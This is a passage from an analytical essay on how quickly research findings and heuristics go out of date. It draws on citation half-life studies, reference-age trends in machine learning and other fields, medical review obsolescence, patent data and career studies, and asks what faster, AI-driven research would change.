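AI systems can already shorten the first step, running the experiment, when a computer can score the result. In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) point to systems such as AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps those that score better. They add that most research requires choosing a direction before such a score is available. Faster coding and analysis would still help in those cases but would not remove the computing time.

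Repeating a result at larger scale is harder to speed up. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, and finding out can take a training run of weeks or months. Using more chips shortens the run up to a point, but takes those chips away from other experiments. If the equipment doesn't exist yet, as when the Higgs boson was predicted, researchers also have to wait for it to be built. AI could improve the design and planning, but would speed up construction much less.

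The time other researchers take to adopt a method looks like it could be shortened far more. Training word2vec on 1.6 billion words took less than a day, and the best translation model in the original transformer paper trained in three and a half days on eight graphics chips. Yet it took 17 months to learn whether word2vec had paid off, and 16 months for the transformer. Most of that time went on people noticing the work, thinking of uses for it, trying it and writing up what they found.

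This supports the best reply to the claim that verdicts on research directions will lag behind. AI researchers could read each new result the day it appears, test it on their own problems and report back within days. If a thousand of them had done this in 2013, they might have compared word2vec with the older methods in a week, including the tuning that Levy and colleagues examined two years later. In a field that moves ten times faster, a lesson that arrives after a week keeps 97% of its advantage.

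The reply is much weaker for directions that need a large training run. If 0.3 years of the latency are fixed, even instant adoption raises the remaining share only from 52% to 66%. The reply is weaker still when the verdict depends on real-world effects, such as whether a safety method still works once millions of people use the model or whether a new chip is reliable after a year of service. AI systems can simulate users and wear, but a simulation is only a proxy for what happens later.

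Fast adoption also requires somebody to take an idea seriously. Among the thousand most extreme Sleeping Beauties Ke and colleagues identified, about 80% received at least three quarters of their citations from other disciplines, often because another community found a use for them. Copies of one AI model may all overlook the same idea, and then none of them will test it, even if they could do so quickly. A laboratory could set some copies to retest rejected ideas, or use models with different training, but both would take computing time from the directions that look best.

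## How long scientific findings stay in use

How much of a lesson is still useful when the verdict arrives depends on the half-life of heuristics in the field, and the calculations so far have assumed a value for it. Nobody appears to have followed a large set of research heuristics to see when they stopped working. But researchers have measured how long papers continue to be cited, how soon new trials make a medical review out of date, and how long experts continue to accept a published conclusion. The half-lives they found range from about five to 45 years, partly because a finding can fall out of use long before anyone shows that it is wrong.

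### Apparent and real obsolescence

The term "half-life" became common in studies of the literature after a 1960 article by Burton and Kebler. They used it for the period in which half of the literature now in use was published, since papers don't disintegrate as radioactive atoms do. *A Single Journal Study* (2013) applies their definition to the *Malaysian Journal of Computer Science*. About half of the references in the journal's papers were to work from the previous six years. According to the study, this implies that researchers are less likely to use older articles.

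Researchers may cite few old papers simply because few exist, so a lack of such citations doesn't show that old papers have become less useful. *The ‘Half‐Life’ of Periodical Literature* (Line, 1970) distinguishes "apparent and real obsolescence" in its subtitle. Real obsolescence is each paper's loss of usefulness. Apparent obsolescence is how quickly the number of references falls with the age of the papers cited, which also depends on how fast the literature grows.

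Let the number of papers published each year grow at rate g. Let u be the rate at which a paper's usefulness decays, where usefulness means how likely authors are to cite it compared with a brand-new paper. For every paper published now, the field published e^(−ga) papers a years ago, and each of those is e^(−ua) times as useful as a new one. The number of references to papers of age a is therefore proportional to

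e^(−ga) × e^(−ua) = e^(−(u + g)a).

If papers lose usefulness at a constant rate u and the literature grows at a constant rate g, the number of references to older papers declines with age at rate u + g. The median reference age is then ln 2/(u + g), which is shorter than the half-life of a paper's usefulness, ln 2/u, whenever the literature is growing.

If a field's output grows at 4% a year, it published 67 papers ten years ago for every 100 it publishes today. If a paper's usefulness decays at 7% a year, each of those 67 is now half as useful as a new one, and together they get a third as many references as the 100 new papers. Usefulness has a half-life of 9.9 years, but the median reference is 6.3 years old because the field publishes more papers each year.

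If AI raised the annual growth rate of published papers from 4% to 40% and kept it there, the median reference age would eventually fall to about 1.5 years, even if every paper stayed useful for as long as before. More recent references during an AI boom would therefore be poor evidence that lessons were expiring sooner.

Following papers forward from publication avoids most of this problem. A growing field has more authors who might cite a given old paper, but each has more papers to choose from. If reference lists stay the same length and growth is steady, these effects cancel, and the paper's yearly citations fall at rate u. However, *The Memory of Science* (Pan, Petersen and colleagues, 2016) found that reference lists in the natural sciences are getting longer by 1.8% a year. When lists lengthen at rate k, yearly citations fall at rate u − k, so papers seem to stay in use slightly longer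 than they do.

### Citations counted in years and in papers

Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues used the forward method to measure when a paper's citations peak and how quickly they fall afterward. Their data cover English-language articles and reviews up to 2010, including 10.8 million in clinical medicine, 5.6 million in physics, 4.6 million in chemistry and 2.8 million in molecular biology. They focused on the most cited 10% of papers, which have enough citations each year to analyze statistically, and then repeated the analysis on papers ranked in the top 11% to 30%.

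They divided each paper's yearly citations by its peak and fitted two curves to the decline:

- exponential: βe^(−αt) + γ
- power law: βt^(−α) + γ

In this formula, t is time, α sets the speed of the decline, β sets its size, and γ is the low level at which citations settle. An exponential closes the same share of the remaining gap to γ every year, while a power law drops quickly at first and then more and more slowly. The exponential fitted most papers better, although the share better fitted by the power law has been growing. That may be because citations take more than 20 years on average to settle, and recent papers haven't had that long.

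The typical decay rate rose steadily in all four fields. Citations fell faster in physics and chemistry than in biology and medicine.

Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues then checked the result with a half-life, the number of years from a paper's citation peak to the last year it gets at least half that many citations. For example, a paper that peaks at 20 citations in 1985, drops to 9 in 1990, recovers to 11 in 1994 and never reaches 10 again has a half-life of nine years. The average half-life fell linearly in every field. Medicine and biology ended up with similar values, and so did physics and chemistry.

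Finally, they converted the half-life to event time, which counts papers published instead of years. For the paper in the example, they would count everything published in its discipline from 1986 to 1994. On this measure the half-life stayed roughly constant over the decades, apart from a slight recent rise in medicine and biology. If a field published 100,000 papers a year and had a half-life of ten years, doubling its output would cut the half-life to about five years, because roughly a million papers would appear in either period.

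How long findings stay in use as fields grow is the closest thing to a historical test of the claim that automated research changes conditions sooner (premise 3). No field has been fully automated yet, but many have grown, and the claim implies that findings should fall out of use sooner when people do more research each year. If papers fall out of use after a fixed number of later papers, publishing ten times as many each year would cut their half-life in years to a tenth.

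The result depends on the definition of half-life, however. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues also tried ending the half-life when citations first drop to half of their peak, which would be 1990 in the example. The half-life in years then held steady in each field, so the half-life in papers rose. On that definition, calendar time is a better measure of how long papers stay in use than the number of papers published. The period in which a paper's citations can still recover after their first drop has become shorter.

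That period may look shorter partly because the data end in 2010. A paper whose citations peaked in 1970 had 40 years to recover, compared with only ten for one that peaked in 2000. Unless the analysis corrects for this, half-lives would appear to fall even if nothing had changed. The rising decay rates don't depend on the definition of half-life, but they are also based on fewer years of data for recent papers.

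Growth was also too slow and steady to separate event time clearly from calendar time. Pan and colleagues put the growth of natural science papers at 3.3% a year, so a tenfold increase takes about 70 years. Comparing fields over the same period would be more informative. Pan and colleagues report that stem cell research grows by 17% a year, or tenfold in about 14 years. If fading depends on the number of papers published since, rather than the years passed, stem cell papers should fade much sooner than papers in a field that is barely growing. The comparison would also need to count papers by topic. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues counted whole disciplines, although they point out that a researcher mostly competes for attention with others working on the same topic.

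Even a clean result would show how long papers hold attention, not whether their findings are true. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues explain the faster decay mainly by scholars' limited capacity to keep up with the literature. A paper can lose readers because there is too much else to read, even if nobody has found a better method. AI systems that could read a field's entire output would be less limited in this way, so they might keep citing papers for longer than people do. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues also mention a second explanation, that later results surpass earlier ones. Premise 3 needs this second explanation, but citation counts can't show how much each one contributes.

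### Why reference lists are getting older

Reference lists seem to show the opposite trend. In *Cited Half-Life of the Journal Literature*, Davis and Cochran (2015) analysed data on 13,455 journals from 1997 to 2013. A journal's cited half-life is the median age of its articles that were cited in a given year. The average was 6.5 years, and it rose by 0.13 years annually. About a sixth of the half-lives were recorded only as "more than 10 years". Davis and Cochran counted these as 11 years, but leaving them out hardly changed the trend.

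Among journals with unbroken records, the cited half-life rose in 209 of 229 subject categories, including artificial intelligence. Most of the exceptions were in chemistry and engineering. In energy and fuels, for example, the cited half-life fell by 0.11 years annually. In biochemistry and molecular biology, where Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues found that citations to leading papers were fading faster, it rose by 0.16 years annually.

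Other studies also found that researchers were citing older work. *On the Shoulders of Giants* (2014), a report from Google, found that the share of citations going to articles at least ten years old grew in seven of nine broad subject areas. The exceptions were again engineering and the chemical and material sciences. *Back to the past* (2016) compared cited half-lives in 2003 and 2013 and found much the same pattern. In 2008, Larivière, Archambault and Gingras had already reported that the age of references was rising, using papers from as far back as 1900.

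Davis and Cochran argue that search engines and online archives, which make old papers easier to find, don't account for the trend toward citing older work, because it goes back to the 1960s. They suggest that funders may have moved from fundamental to incremental and applied research, so that authors have to go further back to credit the original ideas.

Under the u + g formula, slower growth in publications would also make references older. Larivière and colleagues hint at this explanation in their subtitle, "From exponential growth to steady-state science". But slower growth can't explain everything Davis and Cochran found. Their figures imply that the cited half-life rose from about 5.5 years in 1997 to about 7.5 in 2013, which in the formula would mean that u + g fell from 12.7% to 9.2%. For growth alone to explain this, the growth rate would have had to fall by 3.5 percentage points,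 more than the entire 3.3% that Pan and colleagues measured. So either papers were staying useful for longer, or the formula is too simple.

Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues found that citations were fading faster. This could be consistent with papers staying useful for longer, because the researchers measured each paper's citations against its own peak. Suppose an early paper peaks at 10 citations a year and still gets 4 a year a decade later, while a more recent one peaks at 20 and still gets 6. The recent paper has lost 70% of its peak and the early one 60%, but the recent paper is getting more citations at the same age.

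Another possibility is that authors now spread their references to older work across more papers. Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues studied only the most cited 30% of papers. Pan and colleagues found that the share of natural science papers with no citations after five years fell from about 30% in 1980 to about 10% in 2005. Citations to leading papers could fall off faster while older papers as a group gained, because authors were citing many more of them.

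Pan and colleagues analysed 837 million references from 32.6 million papers published between 1965 and 2012, much broader data than either side of this dispute had. They found that references had shifted towards papers of intermediate age. In the natural sciences, the share of references to papers less than about six years old fell, as did the share to papers more than about 50 years old. Averaged over the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, the share to papers between those ages rose by 25%.

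To explain this, they built a simulation in which new papers crowd out old ones. An author picks a paper with a probability proportional to

(7 + c) × n⁵,

where c is the number of citations the paper already has and n is the number of papers published in the same year as it. Because n grows over time, the formula favours recent papers. With growth of 3.3% a year, an author choosing between two papers with equal citations is about 15% less likely to pick the one that is a year older. The difference reaches half after a little more than four years. Authors in the simulation also follow the reference lists of papers they have picked, and this leads them back to older work. When Pan and colleagues doubled the share of references found this way, from 20% to 40%, both very recent and very old papers lost ground, as in the real data. Making reference lists grow faster had a similar effect.

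The simulation and the constant half-life in papers have different implications for automation. Suppose AI multiplies a field's output by ten, and output then stays there. If the half-life in papers is constant, papers will fade ten times faster for as long as output remains high. In the simulation, new papers stop crowding out slightly older ones once output levels off, but papers from before the jump become 100,000 times less attractive than equally cited new ones. That is hard to believe, which suggests that a model fitted to slow growth can't be used to predict the effect of a sudden jump.

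Rapid growth may also entrench old work. In the simulations in *The Gerontocratization of Science* (2024), very fast growth was enough by itself to cause stagnation, by reinforcing the advantage of already well-known papers. If automation had the same effect, researchers would keep citing familiar papers even while the best research choices were changing quickly.

### Patents and the arrival of new ideas

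Economists have studied the same problem with patents. In *How High are the Giants' Shoulders*, Caballero and Jaffe (1993) built a model of economic growth in which new ideas make old ones obsolete, so obsolescence depends on the arrival of new ideas rather than just the passage of time. They used patents to represent ideas and patent citations to represent the flow of knowledge between inventors.

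Caballero and Jaffe estimate that ideas became obsolete at about 3% a year early in the twentieth century and about 12% a year in 1990. An idea loses half its value in 23 years at the first rate and in just under six at the second. The increase fits premise 3, but their model can't be used to test it, because they assume that new ideas cause the obsolescence.

Caballero and Jaffe also used the model to estimate that knowledge took one to two years on average to reach other inventors. At an obsolescence rate of 12% a year, an idea that takes a year and a half to spread still has 84% of its value when it arrives. If ideas became obsolete ten times faster but took just as long to spread, 17% would remain.

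Caballero and Jaffe also estimated how fast new products destroy the value of existing ones, a process called creative destruction. For the 1970s, they put the rate at 2–7% a year overall, but as high as 25% in individual sectors. A half-life averaged over all technology could therefore be several times too long for a fast-changing field like AI.

### How long medical conclusions hold

Medicine has the best evidence on whether findings remain valid, not just popular. Doctors rely on systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question and usually pool their results. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005 and looked for signals that they needed updating. These signals included new evidence that changed the statistical significance of a main result or changed the size of the effect by at least half, new information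 about harms, and caveats that would affect treatment.

Half of the reviews went at least 5.5 years without a signal, but 23% had one within two years of publication, and 7% had one before they were published. Much of this early staleness arose between the literature search and publication. Only 4% of reviews had a signal within a year of the end of the search, compared with 15% within a year of publication. This is a small real-world example of premise 5, the claim that judgment is already stale by the time anyone uses it.

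Reviews may go out of date sooner in fields that produce more research. In the 2007 study, signals appeared 2.7 times as often at any given time for reviews of cardiovascular medicine as for others. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites an estimate that reviews stay current for a median of just under three years in fields with high publication rates. But differences between fields can have other causes, and neither figure measures what happens when one field speeds up.

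A signal that a review needs updating also doesn't mean that its conclusion has reversed. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* examined reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017, reviewers had updated 204 of those that pooled results on a main outcome, and the conclusion had changed in only eight, or about 4%. Part of the reason is that 111 of the updates added no new trials to the main analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier work in which 3–9% of Cochrane updates changed the results and conclusions. So although the evidence in a review often changes within a few years, the advice based on it usually stays the same.

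The longest record concerns liver disease. In *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002) collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis, one from each article, published between 1945 and 1999. They modernised the wording and asked six liver specialists whether each conclusion was still true, obsolete but not false, or false. The specialists didn't know when or where the conclusion had appeared, or what kind of study it came from. In 2000, they judged 60% still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. The half-life of the conclusions was 45 years.

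A critic pointed out that this 45-year half-life could be too long, since a conclusion from 1950 that was judged false in 2000 might have been false since 1960. Poynard, Thabut and colleagues (2010) responded in *Hirsch Index and Truth Survival in Clinical Research* by estimating the year each conclusion had failed. They also updated the verdicts to 2009, and only five changed. The half-life was still 45 years, with 85% of conclusions surviving for 20 years and 52% for 40.

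The conclusions didn't fail at a constant rate. If they had, with a half-life of 45 years, about 27% of those remaining would have failed every 20 years. Instead, 15% failed in the first 20 years, and 39% of the survivors failed in the next 20. Someone who had followed them for only the first 20 years would have greatly overestimated how long they would last.

Contrary to what Poynard and colleagues had expected, conclusions from high-quality studies lasted no longer than those from low-quality ones. In randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones. Medical researchers could apparently rely on findings that a treatment failed for much longer than on findings that one worked. It is unclear whether this carries over to AI research, where a method that failed for lack of data or chips may work once these become available, as convolutional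 networks did.

How these results compare with the half-life of a heuristic depends on how an expired conclusion affects a judge. If it leaves her guessing, her advantage halves when half of the conclusions have expired, which takes 45 years for liver disease. If it makes her choose the wrong option, it counts as a flipped verdict, and her advantage halves when only a quarter have expired. That takes about 26 years, based on interpolation between the 20-year and 40-year figures.

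The table uses the more forgiving assumption and shows how much of a judge's advantage would remain after a two-year wait for a verdict, at the measured half-life and at one-tenth of it. The first row uses Davis and Cochran's 6.5 years, corrected for 3.3% growth with the u + g formula.

| What expires | Half-life | Left after two years | Left if expiry is ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of journal articles, corrected for growth | 9.4 years | 86% | 23% |
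| Systematic reviews with no signal for updating | 5.5 years | 78% | 8% |
| Ideas in patents, at the 1990 rate | 5.8 years | 79% | 9% |
| Conclusions about liver disease | 45 years | 97% | 73% |

At the measured half-lives, a two-year wait does little damage in any row. At ten times the speed, the same wait would leave most lessons that expire like medical reviews out of date, but most that expire like conclusions about liver disease would remain useful. Research heuristics probably have half-lives nearer the shorter ones, because a research choice can stop being worthwhile while the finding behind it remains true. Word2vec's win over the older methods in the 2014 comparison is still a true result, but it became obsolete, in the liver specialists' terms, when BERT gave researchers a better option.

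### What citations reveal about research heuristics

Researchers can keep using a heuristic long after they stop citing the paper it came from. When an idea becomes common knowledge, authors use it without giving a source, which the bibliometrician Eugene Garfield called "obliteration by incorporation". Machine learning researchers routinely test a model on data it wasn't trained on, but few cite a paper for the practice, so someone who measured its half-life from citations would wrongly conclude that it had fallen out of use.

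A paper can also keep gathering citations after researchers stop believing its findings. Tatsioni (2007) examined two articles from 1993 that linked vitamin E supplements to a roughly 40% lower risk of heart disease. Many later randomised trials found no such benefit. By the end of 2006 the two articles had 1,395 and 1,234 citations, more than any other papers on the vitamin's benefits. Some authors may have cited them only to disagree, but citation counts include those citations too. In machine learning, authors likewise cite an outdated method when they report that a new one beats it.

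Citations are more useful for dating a change than for measuring how long a heuristic lasts. If most authors in a field switch from citing one family of methods to citing another within two years, the object-level heuristics for choosing between them have probably changed too. But heuristics can also change without such a shift, as they did while the citation ranking of the 2016 language-processing papers stayed steady.

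Citations contain little information about the options researchers rejected, because an idea dropped before the work starts usually leaves no paper to cite. Measuring the half-life of a heuristic directly would require knowing which options researchers had at the time, which they chose, and how the rejected ones would have turned out.

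## Reference age in machine learning and in other fields

Machine learning has grown much faster than most sciences, so it should show more clearly whether research ages with time or with the number of papers published. If lessons expire sooner when people do more research, reference ages should have fallen in machine learning and held steady in slower-growing fields. That happened between 2013 and 2019. But the fall then almost stopped, although researchers kept publishing more papers each year, and growth alone could explain much of the fall.

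### Fifteen fields compared

In *Is there really a Citation Age Bias in NLP?*, Nguyen and Eger (2024) analysed the reference lists of about 300,000 papers from 15 fields, posted on arXiv between 2013 and 2022. arXiv is a website where researchers share papers, often before peer review. For each field and year, they averaged the ages of the references in each paper, then averaged those results across papers. The table shows eight of the fields, starting with the fastest-growing.

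| Field | Papers per year, 2022 relative to 2013 | Mean reference age in 2013 | In 2019 | In 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language processing | ×33 | 10.90 | 6.59 | 6.15 |
| Computer vision | ×22 | 9.54 | 6.02 | 5.93 |
| Machine learning | ×20 | 10.91 | 7.83 | 7.61 |
| Cryptography and security | ×6.2 | 9.71 | 7.88 | 7.59 |
| Statistical methods | ×3.6 | 13.26 | 14.73 | 14.68 |
| Partial differential equations | ×1.8 | 14.93 | 16.29 | 17.17 |
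| Data structures and algorithms | ×1.8 | 12.95 | 14.33 | 14.23 |
| Particle physics (phenomenology) | ×1.1 | 10.34 | 12.41 | 13.66 |

Mean reference age fell by 44% in language processing and 30% in machine learning, but rose by 15% in the mathematics of partial differential equations. Nguyen and Eger expect a rise wherever authors cite all past work evenly, because there is more old work to cite each year. They see the falls in the two AI fields as a natural response to how quickly those fields produce new knowledge.

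A field's own growth doesn't always predict its reference age. Between 2014 and 2022, the number of arXiv papers per year roughly tripled in both statistical methods and the general artificial intelligence category. Mean reference age rose from 13.43 to 14.68 years in statistical methods but fell from 12.21 to 7.24 in artificial intelligence. One likely reason is that papers in the general AI category also cite work from language, vision and machine learning, fields that grew much faster than the category itself.

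The years after 2019 are a harder test for event time. In language processing, the median reference age was three years in both 2019 and 2022. But researchers posted 19,293 language papers on arXiv in the three years to 2022, more than twice the 9,066 posted in the three years to 2019. If papers faded after a fixed number of later papers, as Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues found on one definition, the median should have dropped to about 1.3 years. Three years is a short period, and some of the extra papers may be ones that researchers would once have published only outside arXiv. Even so, such a large increase should have lowered the median at least slightly.

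### Why studies report different ages

Sjøberg (2010), in *Confronting the Myth of Rapid Obsolescence in Computing Research*, argued against the common belief that computing research ages quickly. He found a median reference age of 7.5 years across 382 computing journals. An earlier estimate of four years came from only two journals and four issues of one conference's proceedings. The cited half-life of computing papers also rose from 7.1 years in 2003 to 7.4 in 2007, the fifth-largest increase among 22 disciplines. Sjøberg's data end before deep learning became dominant in AI, but his conclusion still fits the work on algorithms in the table.

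In language processing, the share of older references rose from 1990 to 2014, with one interruption, and then fell. Singh, Rungta and colleagues (2023), in *Forgotten Knowledge*, studied 71,568 papers from the ACL Anthology, the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics. References at least ten years old dropped from about 30% of the total in 2014 to about 17.5% in 2021, which undid the earlier rise.

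*Citation Amnesia* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest comparison. It sampled 1% of the papers in each of 20 fields from a database of about 240 million, and looked separately at language processing and machine learning. Averaged over 1980 to 2023, mean reference age was 9.44 years in language processing, 9.63 in machine learning, 11.52 in mathematics and 14.90 in history. Citation of older work had fallen 12.8% from its 2015 peak in language processing and 5.5% in machine learning, with smaller declines in many other fields.

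For language processing, Singh and colleagues found a mean reference age of 6.01 years, more than three years below Wahle and colleagues' figure. The main reason is probably that the two groups counted different papers. Wahle and colleagues' database assigns about 965,000 papers to language processing, over 13 times as many as the Anthology holds. The Anthology consists mostly of conference and workshop papers, which cite more recent work than journal articles do. Sjøberg found a median reference age of 5.9 years in conference proceedings, 1.6 years less than in journals. He attributes the difference to journals taking about a year longer to publish a paper, during which its references aged, and to journal articles having 70% more references.

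Nguyen and Eger's figures are for single years, while the other two means cover several decades. Their starting figure for language processing comes from only 219 papers from 2013, whose authors may not have been typical of the field. Part of the steep fall on arXiv could therefore be due to a change in who posted there.

Some of their other figures are less reliable. For partial differential equations in 2013, they report a median reference age of ten years, but also that only 17% of references were at least ten years old. These figures contradict each other, so the shares of old references that Singh and colleagues measured are safer to use.

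### How much of the fall comes from growth

Under the u + g formula, the mean reference age is 1/(u + g), where u is the rate at which a paper's usefulness decays and g is the growth rate of the literature. Suppose usefulness in language processing decays at 5% a year. If the literature grows by 4% a year, the mean is 1/0.09, or about 11 years, close to what Nguyen and Eger found for 2013. A 33-fold increase in nine years is a growth rate of about 0.39 a year, which would lower the mean to 1/0.44, or about 2.3 years. Growth alone could therefore produce a larger fall than the observed one, which was to 6.15 years.

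This calculation overstates the effect of growth for two reasons. First, arXiv grew faster than the field because researchers in language processing started posting papers there that they would previously have published only at conferences. Submissions to the main ACL conference rose more slowly, from 664 in 2013 to 3,378 in 2022, a continuous growth rate of about 0.18 a year. Second, the formula assumes that growth has been steady for a long time, but in 2022 authors could still cite a large literature from before the boom.

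To correct for this, we can assume that growth was 4% a year until 2013 and then jumped to a rate g. References made in 2022 to papers from the nine boom years then decline with age at a rate of 0.05 + g, while references to older papers decline at the old rate of 0.09. The table shows the mean reference age under each assumption.

| Measure of growth | Rate per year | Mean if growth had always been this fast | Mean after nine years of it |
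|---|---|---|---|
| Language papers on arXiv | 0.39 | 2.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Submissions to the main ACL conference | 0.18 | 4.3 years | 7.6 years |

The observed reference age of 6.15 years lies between the two values in the last column. If arXiv is the better measure of growth, growth alone would have lowered the reference age by more than it actually fell, so papers must have stayed useful for longer than before. If submissions are the better measure, growth explains about three quarters of the fall, and raising the decay rate of usefulness from 5% to 7% a year would explain the rest.

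That would shorten the half-life of a paper's usefulness from about 14 years to ten. A lesson would then keep 87% of its advantage after a two-year wait, compared with 90% before. A large fall in reference age can therefore accompany a small change in how long research stays useful. The split between 5% decay and 4% growth is an assumption, though, since the 2013 mean determines only their sum.

Growth in submissions explains the size of the fall better than its timing. The mean reference age had already dropped to 6.6 years by 2019 and barely changed afterwards, whereas steady growth would have put it at about 9.2 years in 2019 and 7.6 in 2022. Uneven growth might account for some of this, but a sudden change in which papers were worth citing fits the pattern better.

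Wahle and colleagues deny that growth drives the trend. They divided mean reference age by the logarithm of the number of papers published that year, and the decline remained. But dividing by a growing number makes any fall steeper, so this adjustment cannot remove the effect of growth. It should also use the growth rate instead of the number of papers, because in the u + g formula a field that grows at a steady rate has a constant reference age however large it becomes.

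The correlations between yearly output and reference age are better evidence. In computer science, the correlation was 0.62 from 2000 to 2010 and −0.54 from 2010 to 2020, so higher output can accompany either older or younger references. Either the growth rate or the research itself must have changed.

### Faster turnover, neglect and changing habits

Singh and colleagues attribute the drop after 2014 largely to the large number of new papers and the arrival of deep learning and transformers. Their data on topics support this. Papers with "word alignment" or "Penn Treebank" in the title, which refer to established techniques and data, cited some of the oldest work, while papers about BERT cited some of the newest.

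Nguyen and Eger give the example of metrics for scoring machine-written text. Metrics from the early 2000s dominated for well over a decade, until researchers quickly replaced them with much better ones in the late 2010s. An object-level heuristic about which metric to use would have lasted for years and then expired almost at once. If deep learning had the same effect across the field, reference ages would drop while researchers switched and then level off, which is roughly what happened. This looks more like a one-time shift than like heuristics expiring ever faster.

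Singh and colleagues worry that researchers are also neglecting good older work. They mention anecdotes about young researchers who regard papers more than two or three years old as "old papers" that they need not cite or read. But the falling share of old references exaggerates the neglect, because reference lists grew by 42% between 2014 and 2021. If authors had cited as many old papers as before and only added newer ones, the share would still have fallen from 30% to about 21%. It actually fell to 17.5%, so longer lists account for roughly 70% of the drop. The average paper still cited about 17% fewer old works in 2021 than in 2014.

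Authors still cite old work from fields where it stays relevant. Wahle and colleagues found that language-processing papers cited mathematics and linguistics work that was 13 years old on average, but engineering work that was only 4.1 years old.

*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) describes a clear case of neglect. Reward models score a language model's answers during training and evaluation metrics score them afterwards, but the two research communities seldom cite each other. Gehrmann ran a small translation metric from 2022 on a recent reward-model test that had left out such metrics. For translations from English into Chinese, the metric picked the better translation 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger model. It did much worse on translations into English. Still, a researcher who assumed that anything from 2022 was out of date would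 have missed the best available option for Chinese. When authors overlook methods that still work, reference ages make heuristics seem to expire sooner than they do.

Citation habits can also make references younger, even if research moves no faster, because researchers can cite a preprint months before a journal would have published it. Wahle and colleagues found a mean reference age of five to seven years in papers from companies and up to about 12 in papers from universities, so a larger share of papers from industry would also lower the average.

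But changing habits probably aren't the whole explanation. Nguyen and Eger repeated their analysis on references that an algorithm classed as highly influential, mainly because the citing paper mentioned them often. In the AI fields, the mean age of these references fell by 46%, slightly more than for all references. Merely adding fashionable papers to the end of a list would not have produced that result, although growth in the literature could have.

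### AI-written papers and AI-suggested references

Nobody appears to have extended these yearly series past 2023, so the evidence for later years is scattered. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, studied 1,746 language-processing papers from three conferences in 2025. The average age of the cited work ranged from 2.25 to 3.07 years, depending on why it was cited. These figures are not comparable with the 6.15 years on arXiv in 2022, because Liu and colleagues counted each in-text citation separately, which gives more weight to the recent work that authors discuss most.

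Their main experiment tested how language models cite. They removed each sentence that contained a citation and prompted six models, released in 2024 and 2025, to write a replacement and suggest real papers for it. The models mostly suggested papers with more citations than those the human authors had cited. The age gap between the models' suggestions and the human authors' references was largest for contrasting citations, in which authors criticise earlier work or compare their method with a rival. Human authors' references were most recent in these citations, and the models' suggestions were 1.6 to 3.3 years older.

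The papers in the experiment all appeared after the models' training ended, so the newest rivals could not have been in the training data. But Liu and colleagues found the same pattern among cited works that predate every model's training cutoff, so the cutoff can't be the only cause. A model that suggests two-year-old rivals may also judge a new research idea against outdated competition, though nobody has tested whether models that prefer older citations make worse research choices.

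Other evidence, however, links language models to newer references. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025), a study of bias in model-selected references, cites an earlier experiment in which models favoured recent papers when they generated whole reference lists. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) linked preprints to 101.6 million citations and found that authors who had adopted language models cited work that was about 0.38 years newer on average. They also cited less well-known papers and more books. Authors choose which suggestions to keep and can use AI search to find papers that a model would not recall unaided, so their final lists can differ from a model's suggestions.

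*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with AI help had longer reference lists covering more varied topics, but it warns that some of the additions may be only weakly relevant. AI tools can thus change reference ages without any research heuristic expiring, through the papers they suggest, the length of reference lists and the number of papers researchers publish.

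## Career studies of age, experience and newcomers

Careers are better evidence than reference lists of how well researchers choose their next projects. If heuristics expire, twenty years of experience should be worth less in a field that changes quickly than in one that barely changes. Pay in technical jobs follows this pattern, but the evidence on scientists is mixed. As they age, they cite older work and write fewer papers that displace earlier ones, yet they replace most of what goes out of date. Some of what looks like outdated judgment has other causes, such as reputation, funding and lack of time.

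### How expiry would change the value of experience

Suppose a researcher learns the same amount every year and her lessons have a half-life of h years. After t years, her stock of useful lessons has reached a share of

1 − 2^(−t/h)

of the largest stock she could ever have. If h is five years, that share is 75% after ten years and 94% after twenty, so her second decade adds a quarter to her stock. If h is 20 years, the shares are 29% and 50%, and the second decade adds 71%.

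Expiry alone therefore makes long experience less valuable, but it never makes a veteran worse than a newcomer. She becomes worse only if her expired lessons mislead her or she now learns much less each year than she used to.

Deming and Noray (2020) use a similar model in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, in which workers learn on the job while some of their skills become obsolete. They used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly the skills required in each occupation changed. Earnings rose less with experience in occupations where skills changed faster. In a 2018 working-paper version, the pay advantage of engineering and computer science graduates fell by more than half in their first ten years after college. Many also moved to occupations where skills changed more slowly as they gained experience.

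This matches the prediction well. Deming and Noray grouped these graduates by what they had studied, so the fall can't simply be due to the best ones leaving for management. But other graduates may also start slowly and catch up, and the skills in a job advertisement, such as knowing a particular programming language, are much narrower than research taste.

Veterans may also decline to learn new skills even when they know their old ones are outdated. In *The Economics of Has-Beens*, MacDonald and Weisbach (2004) model an occupation in which technology keeps advancing and older workers don't find it worthwhile to update their skills. Suppose learning a new method means giving up a year's output, then raises output by 10% a year. A researcher with 30 years left to work gains three years' output, while one with five years left gains only half a year's, less than the year given up. If the next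 method replaces this one after two years, even the younger researcher gains only a fifth of a year's output. Faster change can therefore discourage everyone from learning new methods, unless learning them also requires giving up less output.

### Whether older scientists resist new ideas

The physicist Max Planck wrote that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die. Hull, Tessner and Diamond (1978) tested this in *Planck's Principle* by studying how 67 British scientists reacted to Darwin's theory of evolution. Those who held out longest were older on average, but age explained less than 10% of the variation in acceptance. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) report in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that other tests have also found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. They suggest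 that established scientists have too much to lose by resisting such theories once they have appeared, but may find it easier to hold back ordinary advances.

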